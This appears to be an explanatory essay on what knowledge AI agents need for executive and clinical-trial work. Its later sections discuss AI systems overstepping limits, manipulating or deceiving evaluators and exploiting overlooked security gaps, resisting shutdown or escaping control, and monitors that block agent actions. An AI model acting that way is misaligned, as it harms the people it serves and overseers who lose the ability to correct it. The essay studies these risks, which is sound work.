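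The proof concerns a simplified environment with a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state and chooses one of at least two actions. The probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. From any state, the agent can eventually reach any other. In the theorem, a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

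A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent has to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. If the allowed failure rate δ is 10%, the agent has to achieve every goal up to depth *n* at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. For a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 80% of the time, that means at least 72% of the time.

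Richens and colleagues showed that someone who knew how such an agent responds to different goals could work out the environment's probabilities from that alone, with a limited error:

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and *P̂* is the estimate. For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 at a depth *n* of 51 and about 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. Even an unreliable agent needs a good model if its goals are long enough. With a failure rate of 90%, the error at a depth of 5,001 is still at most about 0.03. For a rare event with a probability of 1%, and a failure rate of 10%, the error at a depth of 51 can be as large as 0.02, so the agent might treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

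The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that when someone presses a button in a lift, the doors close 30% of the time. The agent has to press the button 100 times. It can aim for the doors to close at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. If *r* is 10, a good agent chooses "more than 10", because about 30 closings are likely. If *r* is 50, it chooses "at most 50". As *r* rises, a perfect agent switches at 30, so an observer who sees the switch can infer that the probability is about 30%. An imperfect agent may switch earlier or later, so the error in this estimate depends on δ.

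Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the result of its very next action needs no such model. An agent choosing between two buttons only has to rank them by their chance of working, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 30% and 20% or 90% and 80%. Most of a chief executive's goals take many steps, so this exception wouldn't cover the job.

The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from the agents' choices, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The result may therefore hold for agents that are good at most long goals but fail completely at a few.

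### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires an agent to have a model only of the environment in which it works. If the states of that environment are a company's cash, orders and messages, the model only has to cover those. The proof can recover the probability that a tilted cup spills only from an agent that is good at goals involving tilted cups, so it implies nothing about what an executive without such goals knows about cups.

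The model doesn't have to resemble a person's either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that models can represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, then describes a language model that simulates the text environments AI agents work in. An agent could use such a model to predict what a command will do without knowing how a cup feels in the hand.

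Where everyday facts affect results, the agent has to predict their effects, but it may know those effects only as numbers. The hospital's assistant might learn from old records that patients lose a fifth of a liquid dose at home, without knowing that full cups spill. Its plans would be sound until the manufacturer switched to a bottle with a measuring spout. Richens and Tom Everitt had proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned what causes what. Comparing the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in the same environment. An AI executive therefore needs less understanding to run a company that sells the same thing in the same way every year than to run one that keeps launching new products.

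Real organisations also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. A bankrupt company can't return to its earlier state, market conditions change, and an executive can't see a competitor's plans. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent that sees only part of its environment would have to learn about the rest. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to extend the result to such agents. The theorem also shows only that someone could extract a world model from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

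### Learning a job that offers little practice

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished systems that developers train separately for each task from systems that learn new tasks by generalising from previous experience. Training separately for each task works when data are plentiful, as they are for chess or translation, but it works badly for a chief executive's job, because a strategy can take years to succeed or fail and no system could go through thousands of such attempts. Ngo concluded that an AI would have to learn such work mainly by generalising from other tasks. Humans, who did not evolve to run companies, also learn it this way.

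An AI may pick up everyday knowledge from its training whether or not its job requires it. Most training data is currently human writing, so a system that learned to manage from it would also learn many everyday facts. But a developer could instead train a system on programming, games and thousands of simulated companies, none of which need include everyday objects such as cups. The more closely the simulations resemble real companies, the more they weaken Ngo's premise that data on running companies are scarce.

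His comparison with people is also inconclusive. A human executive has handled thousands of objects, but she may bring general habits from that experience to her job, such as checking a claim before acting on it, rather than facts about the objects. A blind executive has different experience and can develop the same habits.

Ngo's argument gives a reason to take a wrong answer about cups seriously even when the job doesn't involve cups. If a system has read thousands of passages implying that full cups spill and still can't work it out, it may be bad at generalising. The same weakness would show up in any job it can learn only by generalising. But the wrong answer might equally be an isolated mistake. The five steps below are a way to find out which is more likely and how much harm the missing knowledge would do.

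### Find where the job uses the knowledge

A tester can start with the US Department of Labor's occupational database, O*NET. For each occupation, eight analysts rate the importance of 52 abilities from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). The table gives the average ratings of some reasoning, perceptual and manual abilities for chief executives and three kinds of scientist.

| Ability | Chief executives | Epidemiologists | Chemists | Zoologists |
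|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding speech and its ideas | 4.63 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Deductive reasoning | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Inductive reasoning | 4.00 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Noticing that something is wrong | 4.00 | 4.25 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Near vision | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.50 |
| Telling colours apart | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 2.75 |
| Hearing sensitivity | 2.13 | 1.63 | 2.13 | 2.50 |
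| Judging depth | 1.75 | 1.38 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Steady arms and hands | 1.38 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.38 |
| Manual dexterity | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 2.00 |

All eight analysts gave manual dexterity the lowest possible rating for chief executives. Epidemiologists, whose work is the closest of the three sciences to planning the hospital's trial, also need very little of it. Chemists need both manual dexterity and the ability to tell colours apart. Near vision is the only visual ability in the table with a high rating for executives, and they presumably use it largely for reading, which a language model does without eyes. On these ratings, a lack of perceptual experience should matter much less for an executive's work than for laboratory work.

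The ratings are easy to over-interpret because they cover abilities, not knowledge. An executive can know that wobbly chairs annoy customers without having sharp eyesight. There is also little reason for the database, or a job advertisement, to list everyday facts that every applicant knows. The ratings are averages for an occupation, so they don't distinguish the head of a furniture company from the head of a software company.

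The tester should also go through the records of a finished project with someone who worked on it, marking each step that depended on how something looks, feels or moves. In a blood-pressure trial, one such step is making sure the placebo tastes like the drug, since patients who can tell them apart will know which group they are in. The planners also have to consider whether elderly patients can open the bottle, whether a cuff will fit over a thick sleeve, and whether a courier might leave the medicine in the sun. This method is slow, and the person may overlook some steps because they rely on knowledge that is obvious to her. A second reader from outside the field may notice different ones.

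### Look for a substitute

Even when a job uses perceptual knowledge, the person doing it may not need to have that knowledge. In O*NET's description, chief executives direct operations "with the help of subordinate executives and staff managers". An executive who can't judge a chair can ask the head of design. Instruments and records can also substitute for perception. A thermometer gives the temperature as a number, and a log of returned goods shows which chairs wobble.

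The zoologist Geerat Vermeij, who has been blind since he was three, studies the shells of living and fossil molluscs by touch, as he describes in his autobiography, *Privileged Hands* (1997). He can feel the thickness of a shell, the shape of its opening, and the scars where the animal repaired damage after a predator's attack. From such evidence he argued that shells became better defended over millions of years as predators became more dangerous. Other people read scientific papers to him, and he takes notes in Braille. He can't feel colour, so he depends on others to describe it.

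The analysts' ratings describe how most people do a job, but people can do it in other ways. For zoologists, the ratings put near vision at 3.50 and finger dexterity at only 2.25, so anyone who relied on them would have steered Vermeij away from zoology. Another blind scientist, the astronomer Wanda Díaz-Merced, turns telescope data into sound and listens for patterns. For an AI that reads only text, the equivalent would be to turn what a sensor or a colleague perceives into numbers or words.

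Vermeij's case gives only limited reason for optimism about AI. Like the blind chief executive, he still had his other senses, and he chose a field in which touch is unusually informative. We also can't tell from one scientist's success how many others tried similar methods and gave up.

A substitute is useful only if the system consults it when needed. Testers can check this by making a knowledgeable colleague available and counting how often the system asks for help at the steps where it should. The colleague should answer only what the system asks, because helpful people correct mistakes without mentioning them, which makes the system look more competent than it is. A second AI is a poor substitute if it lacks the same knowledge, as happened when Anthropic's shop used one model for both the shopkeeper and its supervisor.

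### Supply the missing fact and rerun the task

Next, testers give the system the same task many times, sometimes with the missing fact and sometimes without it, and compare the results. For the hospital, the fact might be that patients spill some liquid when they drink from a full cup. The gap matters if the assistant writes better plans with the fact than without it.

The tester needs a third version with a general reminder, such as "consider what patients will physically do", but without the fact itself. With only two versions, the fact may seem to have helped when any mention of cups would have prompted the assistant to think about how patients take the drug. On the car-wash question, a model did much better when it merely had to describe the situation first. Different combinations of results across the three versions point to different causes.

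| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the fact improves the plans | The system lacked the fact, and the job uses it |
| The fact and the reminder help equally | The system had the knowledge but didn't use it |
| Neither helps, and the plans stay bad | The trouble lies elsewhere |
| The plans are good in every version | The job doesn't depend on this fact, or the system gets round it |

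The third result is probably common. Erdil and Barnett discussed it in connection with Claude's attempts to play Pokémon. Erdil pointed out that "common sense" used to mean knowledge about the world, which models already have more of than most people. He thought models lacked the ability to carry out a plan sensibly. If he is right, giving an agent a list of facts won't help it much.

This experiment needs about 39 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of good plans from 50% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. Three versions therefore take nearly 120 runs, and somebody has to judge every plan without knowing which version it came from.

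The tester can also reverse the experiment by changing a physical detail and seeing whether the plan changes with it. If the medicine now comes in sealed single-dose tubes that patients squeeze into their mouths, a warning about full cups should disappear from the plan. If the warning stays, the AI probably copied it from somewhere.

The experiment's main weakness is that the tester has to know which fact is missing. Nobody knows this in real work, and finding the relevant fact among thousands of irrelevant ones may be the hardest part. A system that does well once it is given the fact about cups may still lack the one about couriers and hot vans. The experiment is more useful for explaining past failures than for ruling out future ones.

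### Estimate how errors add up

A small error rate can ruin a long project. Suppose that a project has 200 steps, that 10 of them need everyday knowledge, and that the system gets each of those 10 wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through all 10 without an error is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If a checker catches and corrects nine errors in ten, only 1% of these steps end in an uncorrected error, and the chance rises to

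$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

The number of steps that need everyday knowledge matters as much as the error rate. If all 200 steps needed it, even a 1% error rate would leave only about a 13% chance of an error-free project, so it is worth counting those steps before worrying about a quiz score.

If the system gets each of the other 190 steps wrong 0.5% of the time, it has a 39% chance of completing them all without an error, so they lower the chance of success nearly as much as the 10 steps that need everyday knowledge. The whole project then has about a 13% chance of success without a checker and 35% with a checker that covers only those 10 steps. To get much higher than that, the tester would have to reduce errors in the other 190 steps too.

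This estimate can be wrong in either direction, because the errors probably aren't independent. A system that misunderstands liquids may get all 10 steps wrong in one project and none in another. In the extreme case, a single misunderstanding affects 10% of projects and spoils every relevant step in them, so 90% of projects are free of errors even without a checker. But errors are harder to catch if the checker has the same misunderstanding. A copy of the same model may catch almost none of them, in which case the improvement from 35% to 90% disappears.

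A project can also succeed despite errors, because some mistakes matter much less than others. Say a project has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of a mistake. If a mistake costs $1 million in the dosing instructions and $100 in any other step, the expected loss is about $100,000, nearly all of it from the dosing instructions. A checker who looks only at those instructions and catches nine in ten errors reduces the expected loss to about $10,000, though the chance of an error somewhere in the project hardly changes. A tester therefore needs to know what each kind of mistake would cost and which mistakes people could correct later.

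The 10% is uncertain. A rate from short questions may be too low for real work, which rarely comes with hints, or too high if the system can look things up. The best way to estimate it is to test the system on a sample of the steps that the tester marked in a finished project, with the same tools it will have at work.

### Look for bottlenecks

Missing knowledge can limit a system's usefulness even when it causes no errors. By Amdahl's law, if 80% of the working time on a project is eliminated, the project goes at most five times faster, because the other 20% still takes as long as before. If that 80% is only made ten times faster, the project goes about 3.6 times faster.

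Suppose the hospital's trial takes eight weeks to plan, 30 to recruit patients, 12 to treat the last of them, and six to analyse. An assistant that plans and analyses instantly cuts the trial from 56 weeks to 42, making it a third faster, but patients still have to take the drug for 12 weeks. Substitutes for missing knowledge, such as asking a person, can also become a bottleneck. If an agent can do 190 of a project's 200 steps in an hour but has to ask a person about the other 10, and each answer takes half a working day, the project takes a week and the agent spends nearly all of it waiting.

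Erdil's doubts about automating research rest on a broader version of this argument. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), he and Barnett argue that most of a researcher's tasks depend on agency, on handling several kinds of input such as images and sound, and on staying coherent over long stretches of work, rather than on reasoning. An AI that only reasons well would therefore speed up part of the job and leave the rest as the bottleneck. By the time AI could do the whole job, they argue, it could also do most other jobs, and automating those would be worth far more. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, which summarises and criticises the article, gives their historical evidence that research and development has contributed only about 20% of labour productivity growth.

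Erdil's forecasts have moved towards those of his opponents. His median forecast for when AI could do any remote job was 40 years away in November 2023 and about 30 in his conversation with Barnett. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) later put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away. Erdil told Barnett that the leading AI companies' revenue had surprised him most. He regards revenue as better evidence than mathematics scores, presumably because customers pay for work they can use.

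Many people in the industry expect AI to have its largest effects through research. The Epoch AI article names Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis among them. Those who expect automated research to come first usually mean AI research. AI research takes place on computers, so an agent needs no hands, and a program can check many of the results quickly. Agents could also work much faster than people and in large numbers. The better AI systems they produced could then help remove bottlenecks in other fields.

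Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) is an example of this view. Its author raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. One reason was that agents had become so good at very large programming tasks. But he limits that claim to tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas, and he still thinks full automation by 2028 is unlikely.

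The evidence partly supports both sides. Programming has advanced faster than Erdil's argument would suggest, but agents given a whole research project still chose badly between ideas and forgot instructions. On 9 October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked whether AI could automate AI research and development yet, and answered, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." Of the abilities on Erdil and Barnett's list, only handling images and sound is close to everyday perceptual knowledge. So even if Erdil is right that research will take decades to automate, a system's answers about spilled coffee would be a poor guide to when it will happen.

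A bottleneck calculation depends on a list of tasks, and the list can make a system look too capable if it leaves out part of the job. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasts that divided AI research into many tasks and predicted the automation of each. Such a list may leave out deciding which tasks to do and fitting the results together, which are also part of the job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher estimates when AI will be able to do several pieces of his work well enough for him to use the results. He adds that he doesn't necessarily expect to lose his job by early 2029.

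The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because people rearrange their work when part of it becomes much faster. If analysis takes minutes instead of weeks, the hospital can examine the results during the trial, under rules set in advance, and stop early if the drug clearly works. The trial would then need fewer patients, which would shorten recruitment even though the assistant can't speed it up directly. A calculation based on the old sequence of steps leaves out this gain, so the hospital should time a few whole projects with the assistant before deciding how much it helps.

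## What an assistant must know about people to do what they meant

An assistant can know all it needs to about drugs or money and still do the wrong thing because it misjudges what its employer wanted. Suppose the hospital tells its assistant to recruit 400 patients by March. Nobody at the hospital thinks to add that it mustn't play down the side effects, sign up people who are too confused to consent, or count the same patient twice, because a human colleague would take that for granted.

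### Why instructions leave so much out

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, illustrates this with a story about a household robot, retold in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*. The robot is looking after hungry children when it finds the fridge empty and sees the family cat. Its owners never told it not to cook the cat. The robot may know a lot about cats and cooking, but it doesn't know that the family values this cat more as a pet than as food, which is a fact about people.

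The owners could add a rule against cooking pets. Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that nobody could ever finish adding such rules. He imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which restarts time unless a chosen outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets it to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws the mother's body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

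A human rescuer wouldn't consider either plan. People reject terrible plans by imagining the result and seeing that they don't want it, not by storing a rule against each one. A complete list of exceptions would have to record that judgement for every possible outcome, so Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless the device shares all the values behind it.

How bad the results are depends on how hard the device pushes. It changes the chance of each outcome according to

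$$P_{\text{new}}(o) \propto P(o)\,\bigl(1 - r(o)\bigr)$$

where *P*(*o*) is the ordinary chance of outcome *o*, and *r*(*o*) is the chance that the device restarts time when *o* happens. Suppose that firefighters have a 10% chance of rescuing the mother, and that the chance of the explosion is one in a million. If the device restarts time after 99% of rescues and 1% of explosions, a rescue is still about 1,000 times as likely as an explosion. If it accepts only one rescue in a billion, the explosion becomes about 10,000 times as likely as a rescue.

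An assistant therefore needs few explicit conditions if it chooses among the plans people usually make, but a great many if it searches hard for the highest score. Language models learn from human writing, so their first plans tend to be ordinary. Strange plans become more likely when the ordinary ones fail, as when Qwen turned to invoices after email providers blocked it.

Russell's own solution is to make the machine unsure of what people want. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he proposed that a machine should aim only to realise human values, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them by observing people's choices. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it. Say the hospital's assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the hospital would value a plan at +10, and a 20% chance that it would value it at −20. If the assistant simply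 goes ahead, the expected value is

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$$

If the assistant asks first and the hospital vetoes the plan when it is bad, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. That is 4 more than if it acts without asking, so asking is worthwhile if the hospital judges correctly and the delay reduces the value by less than 4.

An assistant that is certain what people want has no reason to ask them, even if it is wrong. A robot that has never considered that anyone might object to cooking the cat will cook it without asking. Russell also acknowledged that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their choices don't always reveal their values. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, raised a different problem in a talk in December 2025. He expects that a capable system will eventually resolve its uncertainty, perhaps in a way people dislike, and will then have no reason to defer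 to them.

### How much the job requires

Every request has unstated conditions, but understanding them takes much more knowledge of people in some jobs than in others.

| Request | A literal plan that fails | What the assistant needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Prove this conjecture | Prove a weaker statement that fits the wording | What mathematicians meant by the question |
| Find a drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish | Suggest bleach | That the drug is for patients |
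| Recruit 400 patients by March | Play down the side effects | What free consent involves |
| Find out why staff are leaving | Read their private messages | What employees expect to keep private |
| Cut the wage bill by 10% | Dismiss the best-paid engineers | Whom the company depends on, and who will leave with them |

A scientist's assistant needs knowledge of people mainly to understand the request. In mathematics or chemistry, a specialist can often write down most of the conditions an answer must meet, and a proof checker or a laboratory test can catch some misunderstandings. The assistant needs to know more when people are the subject of the research. For example, it needs to know that patients may stop taking a drug once they feel better and then tell the doctor they finished it.

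A chief executive's assistant needs this knowledge for nearly everything. It has to predict how customers, staff and competitors will react, and several of the failures in AI-run businesses came from social misunderstandings. It also has to know particular people. If the chief executive writes "deal with the supplier" after a late delivery, she may want a phone call, a discount or a new supplier, and a colleague who has worked with her for years will probably know which.

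Neither assistant needs a better understanding of morality than its employer has. A conscientious employee can do what a manager meant without being a moral philosopher, as long as he recognises when to ask.

### The proposal to withhold knowledge of people

Some researchers have proposed building AI that knows as little about people as possible, for safety reasons. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case in "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019). They wanted more research on systems that work without modelling people, but didn't claim that their arguments were decisive.

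Kumar and Garrabrant first argue that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI knows about people. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport system, and experts who examine the design think it looks good. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about people, the design probably looks good because it is good, but an AI that also knows what experts find convincing may have produced a design that merely looks good. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes a high score weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

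The effect can be large. Say that half of an AI's designs are good and that experts approve all of the good ones. If experts also approve 5% of the bad designs, the chance that an approved design is good is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 95\%$$

If the AI has learned to make bad designs convincing, and experts approve 80% of them, the figure falls to about 56%. The experts are just as skilled, but their approval is much weaker evidence. Ignorance of people doesn't completely remove the problem, because developers who keep adjusting a system until its designs pass will also favour designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker.

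Their second argument is that a system with a good psychological model of people can more easily manipulate them, hide activity from them and predict which security loopholes they will overlook. They also worry about programming errors. If a developer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's goal, a system meant to solve puzzles will fail to solve them, while one meant to satisfy human preferences will try to frustrate those preferences.

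In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of the idea that he called *STEM AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. Such a system might still be extremely valuable, for example by working out how proteins fold. But Hubinger pointed out that it couldn't help make AI do what people want, since that requires thinking about people. It might therefore speed up the development of dangerous technology without helping anyone control it.

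### Whether filtering could remove it

Developers could try to keep knowledge of people out of a model by filtering its training data, a method that can work for narrower subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models after removing documents related to biological weapons. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The ignorance lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, over ten times as long as with earlier methods of suppressing knowledge after training.

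In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from training data while keeping biology. They removed individual words and word fragments, called tokens, instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing.

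Neither experiment tried to remove knowledge of people, which would be far harder. A classifier can recognise medical text, but people wrote nearly all of the training text and appear in much of it. Even a mathematics textbook shows what its author expected readers to find difficult. As Kumar and Garrabrant note, abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Models can also learn a lot from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

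An assistant could also learn about people after its training. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the prompt. A company's assistant would read staff emails every day, and these contain a lot about what people want, fear and believe. To keep the assistant ignorant of people, the company would have to withhold most of its records.

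Rathi and Radford also found that, after some extra training, their filtered models could refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones, so a model doesn't have to understand a subject to recognise questions about it. As a compromise, an assistant that knew little about people might learn to pass every question about them to a human. But the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The assistant might similarly recognise that a recruitment plan involves patients but be unable to tell a fair plan from a deceptive one, so it would have to refer both to a human.

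Withholding knowledge of people is most practical where a request needs little interpretation and someone can check the result without trusting the system, as with a proof in Lean. It doesn't suit a chief executive's assistant. Without that knowledge, the assistant couldn't manipulate anyone, but it would misread its instructions, which is also dangerous. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all. Today's language models have already learned a great deal about people, so anyone who wants a system without that knowledge has to start again with different training data.

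### An AI that understands but has no goals

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI may know as much about people as about anything else, but it has no goals in the world. It explains observations and answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

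$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, data}) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \text{data})\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, T)$$

Suppose patients are dropping out of the hospital's trial. The system assigns a 70% probability to the theory that side effects are the cause and 30% to the theory that the journey is too long. The hospital asks whether free taxis would halve the number of dropouts. If the chance that they would is 10% under the first theory and 90% under the second, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%. The calculation doesn't depend on what anyone hopes the answer will be, so the system has no incentive to flatter the hospital or make taxis sound attractive.

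Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate how likely the action is to cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Unlike STEM AI, a supervisor that knows about people could judge whether the family would object to the robot's dinner plans.

One objection is that people can easily turn such a system into an agent. A short program could list possible actions, query the system for the one most likely to raise profits, carry it out and repeat. Companies would have a strong incentive to do this. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that systems which act are more useful than systems which only advise, and learn better because they can choose what to observe and compute. A chief executive who had to approve each of an assistant's thousands of daily steps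 would limit how fast it could work.

Critics also doubt that understanding can be cleanly separated from pursuing goals. Finding a good theory takes a long search, and a system that chooses which calculations or experiments to do next is already planning. Bengio and colleagues could reply that planning a calculation is much less dangerous than planning to change the world. But their 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't show that a very capable system trained this way would plan only calculations.

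Someone also has to define harm for the supervisor. If the definition is a list, it will have the same gaps as the instructions. If it refers to what people would object to, the supervisor needs an accurate understanding of people, and its errors about them matter as much as the agent's would have.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A fraudster may understand exactly what his victims want and use that knowledge to rob them. An AI could in principle also combine good understanding with bad aims. People were citing Yudkowsky's essay on wishes as proof that he had once thought it would be very hard to get a superintelligent AI to understand or predict human values. In May 2024 he added a note saying that the essay was about how much has to go into a system to make it want the right things, and that predicting what people want is a separate matter. On this view, even if GPT-6 Astra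 could explain perfectly why nobody should cook the cat, we would still know little about whether it would cook the cat.

The usual reply is that understanding makes the right aim much easier to specify. The user of the Outcome Pump had to describe a rescue in terms of distance, because the device had no concept of a rescue. A language model has that concept, so its developers can refer to it in an instruction or reward behaviour that fits it. Carlsmith contrasts this with evolution, which could not make animals directly want to spread their genes because they had no concept of genes. AI systems learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before their developers begin to shape their behaviour, so these concepts can become motives.

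An assistant may understand what people meant and still not be motivated to do it. Developers reward behaviour that looks good to whoever evaluates it, and a system that understands people has concepts of both what they meant and what they will approve. The two agree in most training examples, but they differ when the evaluator makes a mistake, and training then favours what the evaluator will approve. This is Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about checking, applied to motives, and it gets worse as the system's understanding of people improves.

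Carlsmith thinks an assistant's motives may not have to be exactly right. He argues that perfect values would matter for an AI with unlimited power over the world, but that developers should instead build assistants that follow instructions safely. Such an assistant could refuse an immoral order without resisting attempts to shut it down or retrain it. He compares imperfect motives to the errors of image classifiers, which can mistake a specially altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus. Those errors don't show that a classifier will fail on the pictures it processes in ordinary use. Similarly, odd motives are catastrophic only if they lead to a dangerous action in a situation that actually occurs.

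His essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* adds that sabotage, attempts to escape human control and direct harm to people would flagrantly contradict most reasonable instructions. An assistant can therefore avoid the worst behaviour without a subtle understanding of what its employer wants, as long as it is motivated to follow instructions at all. This is a good answer to the claim that any imperfection leads to disaster. It does less to protect the patients in the hospital's trial, because an assistant told to recruit 400 people by March could play down a side effect without contradicting that instruction.

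It can be hard to tell whether a system misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. Suppose a developer delays the release of a new model because it didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests. The developer couldn't tell from those tests whether the model misunderstood the limits, forgot them during a long task, or understood them and went ahead anyway.

A tester can partly separate these explanations. After an agent oversteps, the tester describes the action to the same model in a new session and asks whether the original instructions allowed it. If the model wrongly says yes, it probably misunderstood the instructions. If it correctly says no, the tester can rerun the task with a reminder of the limits just before the critical step. If the agent then stays within the limits, it had probably lost track of them the first time. If it oversteps again, more knowledge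 of people is unlikely to solve the problem. The test is weaker if the model can tell it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would at work.

The remedies differ too. If the agent misunderstood the limits, it needs clearer instructions or an example. If it forgot them, it needs better notes or reminders in the harness. If it understands the limits and ignores them, the hospital has to enforce them from outside, for instance by giving it a bank card with a low spending limit or requiring a nurse to confirm each patient's consent. The hospital can take these precautions before it knows which explanation is right.
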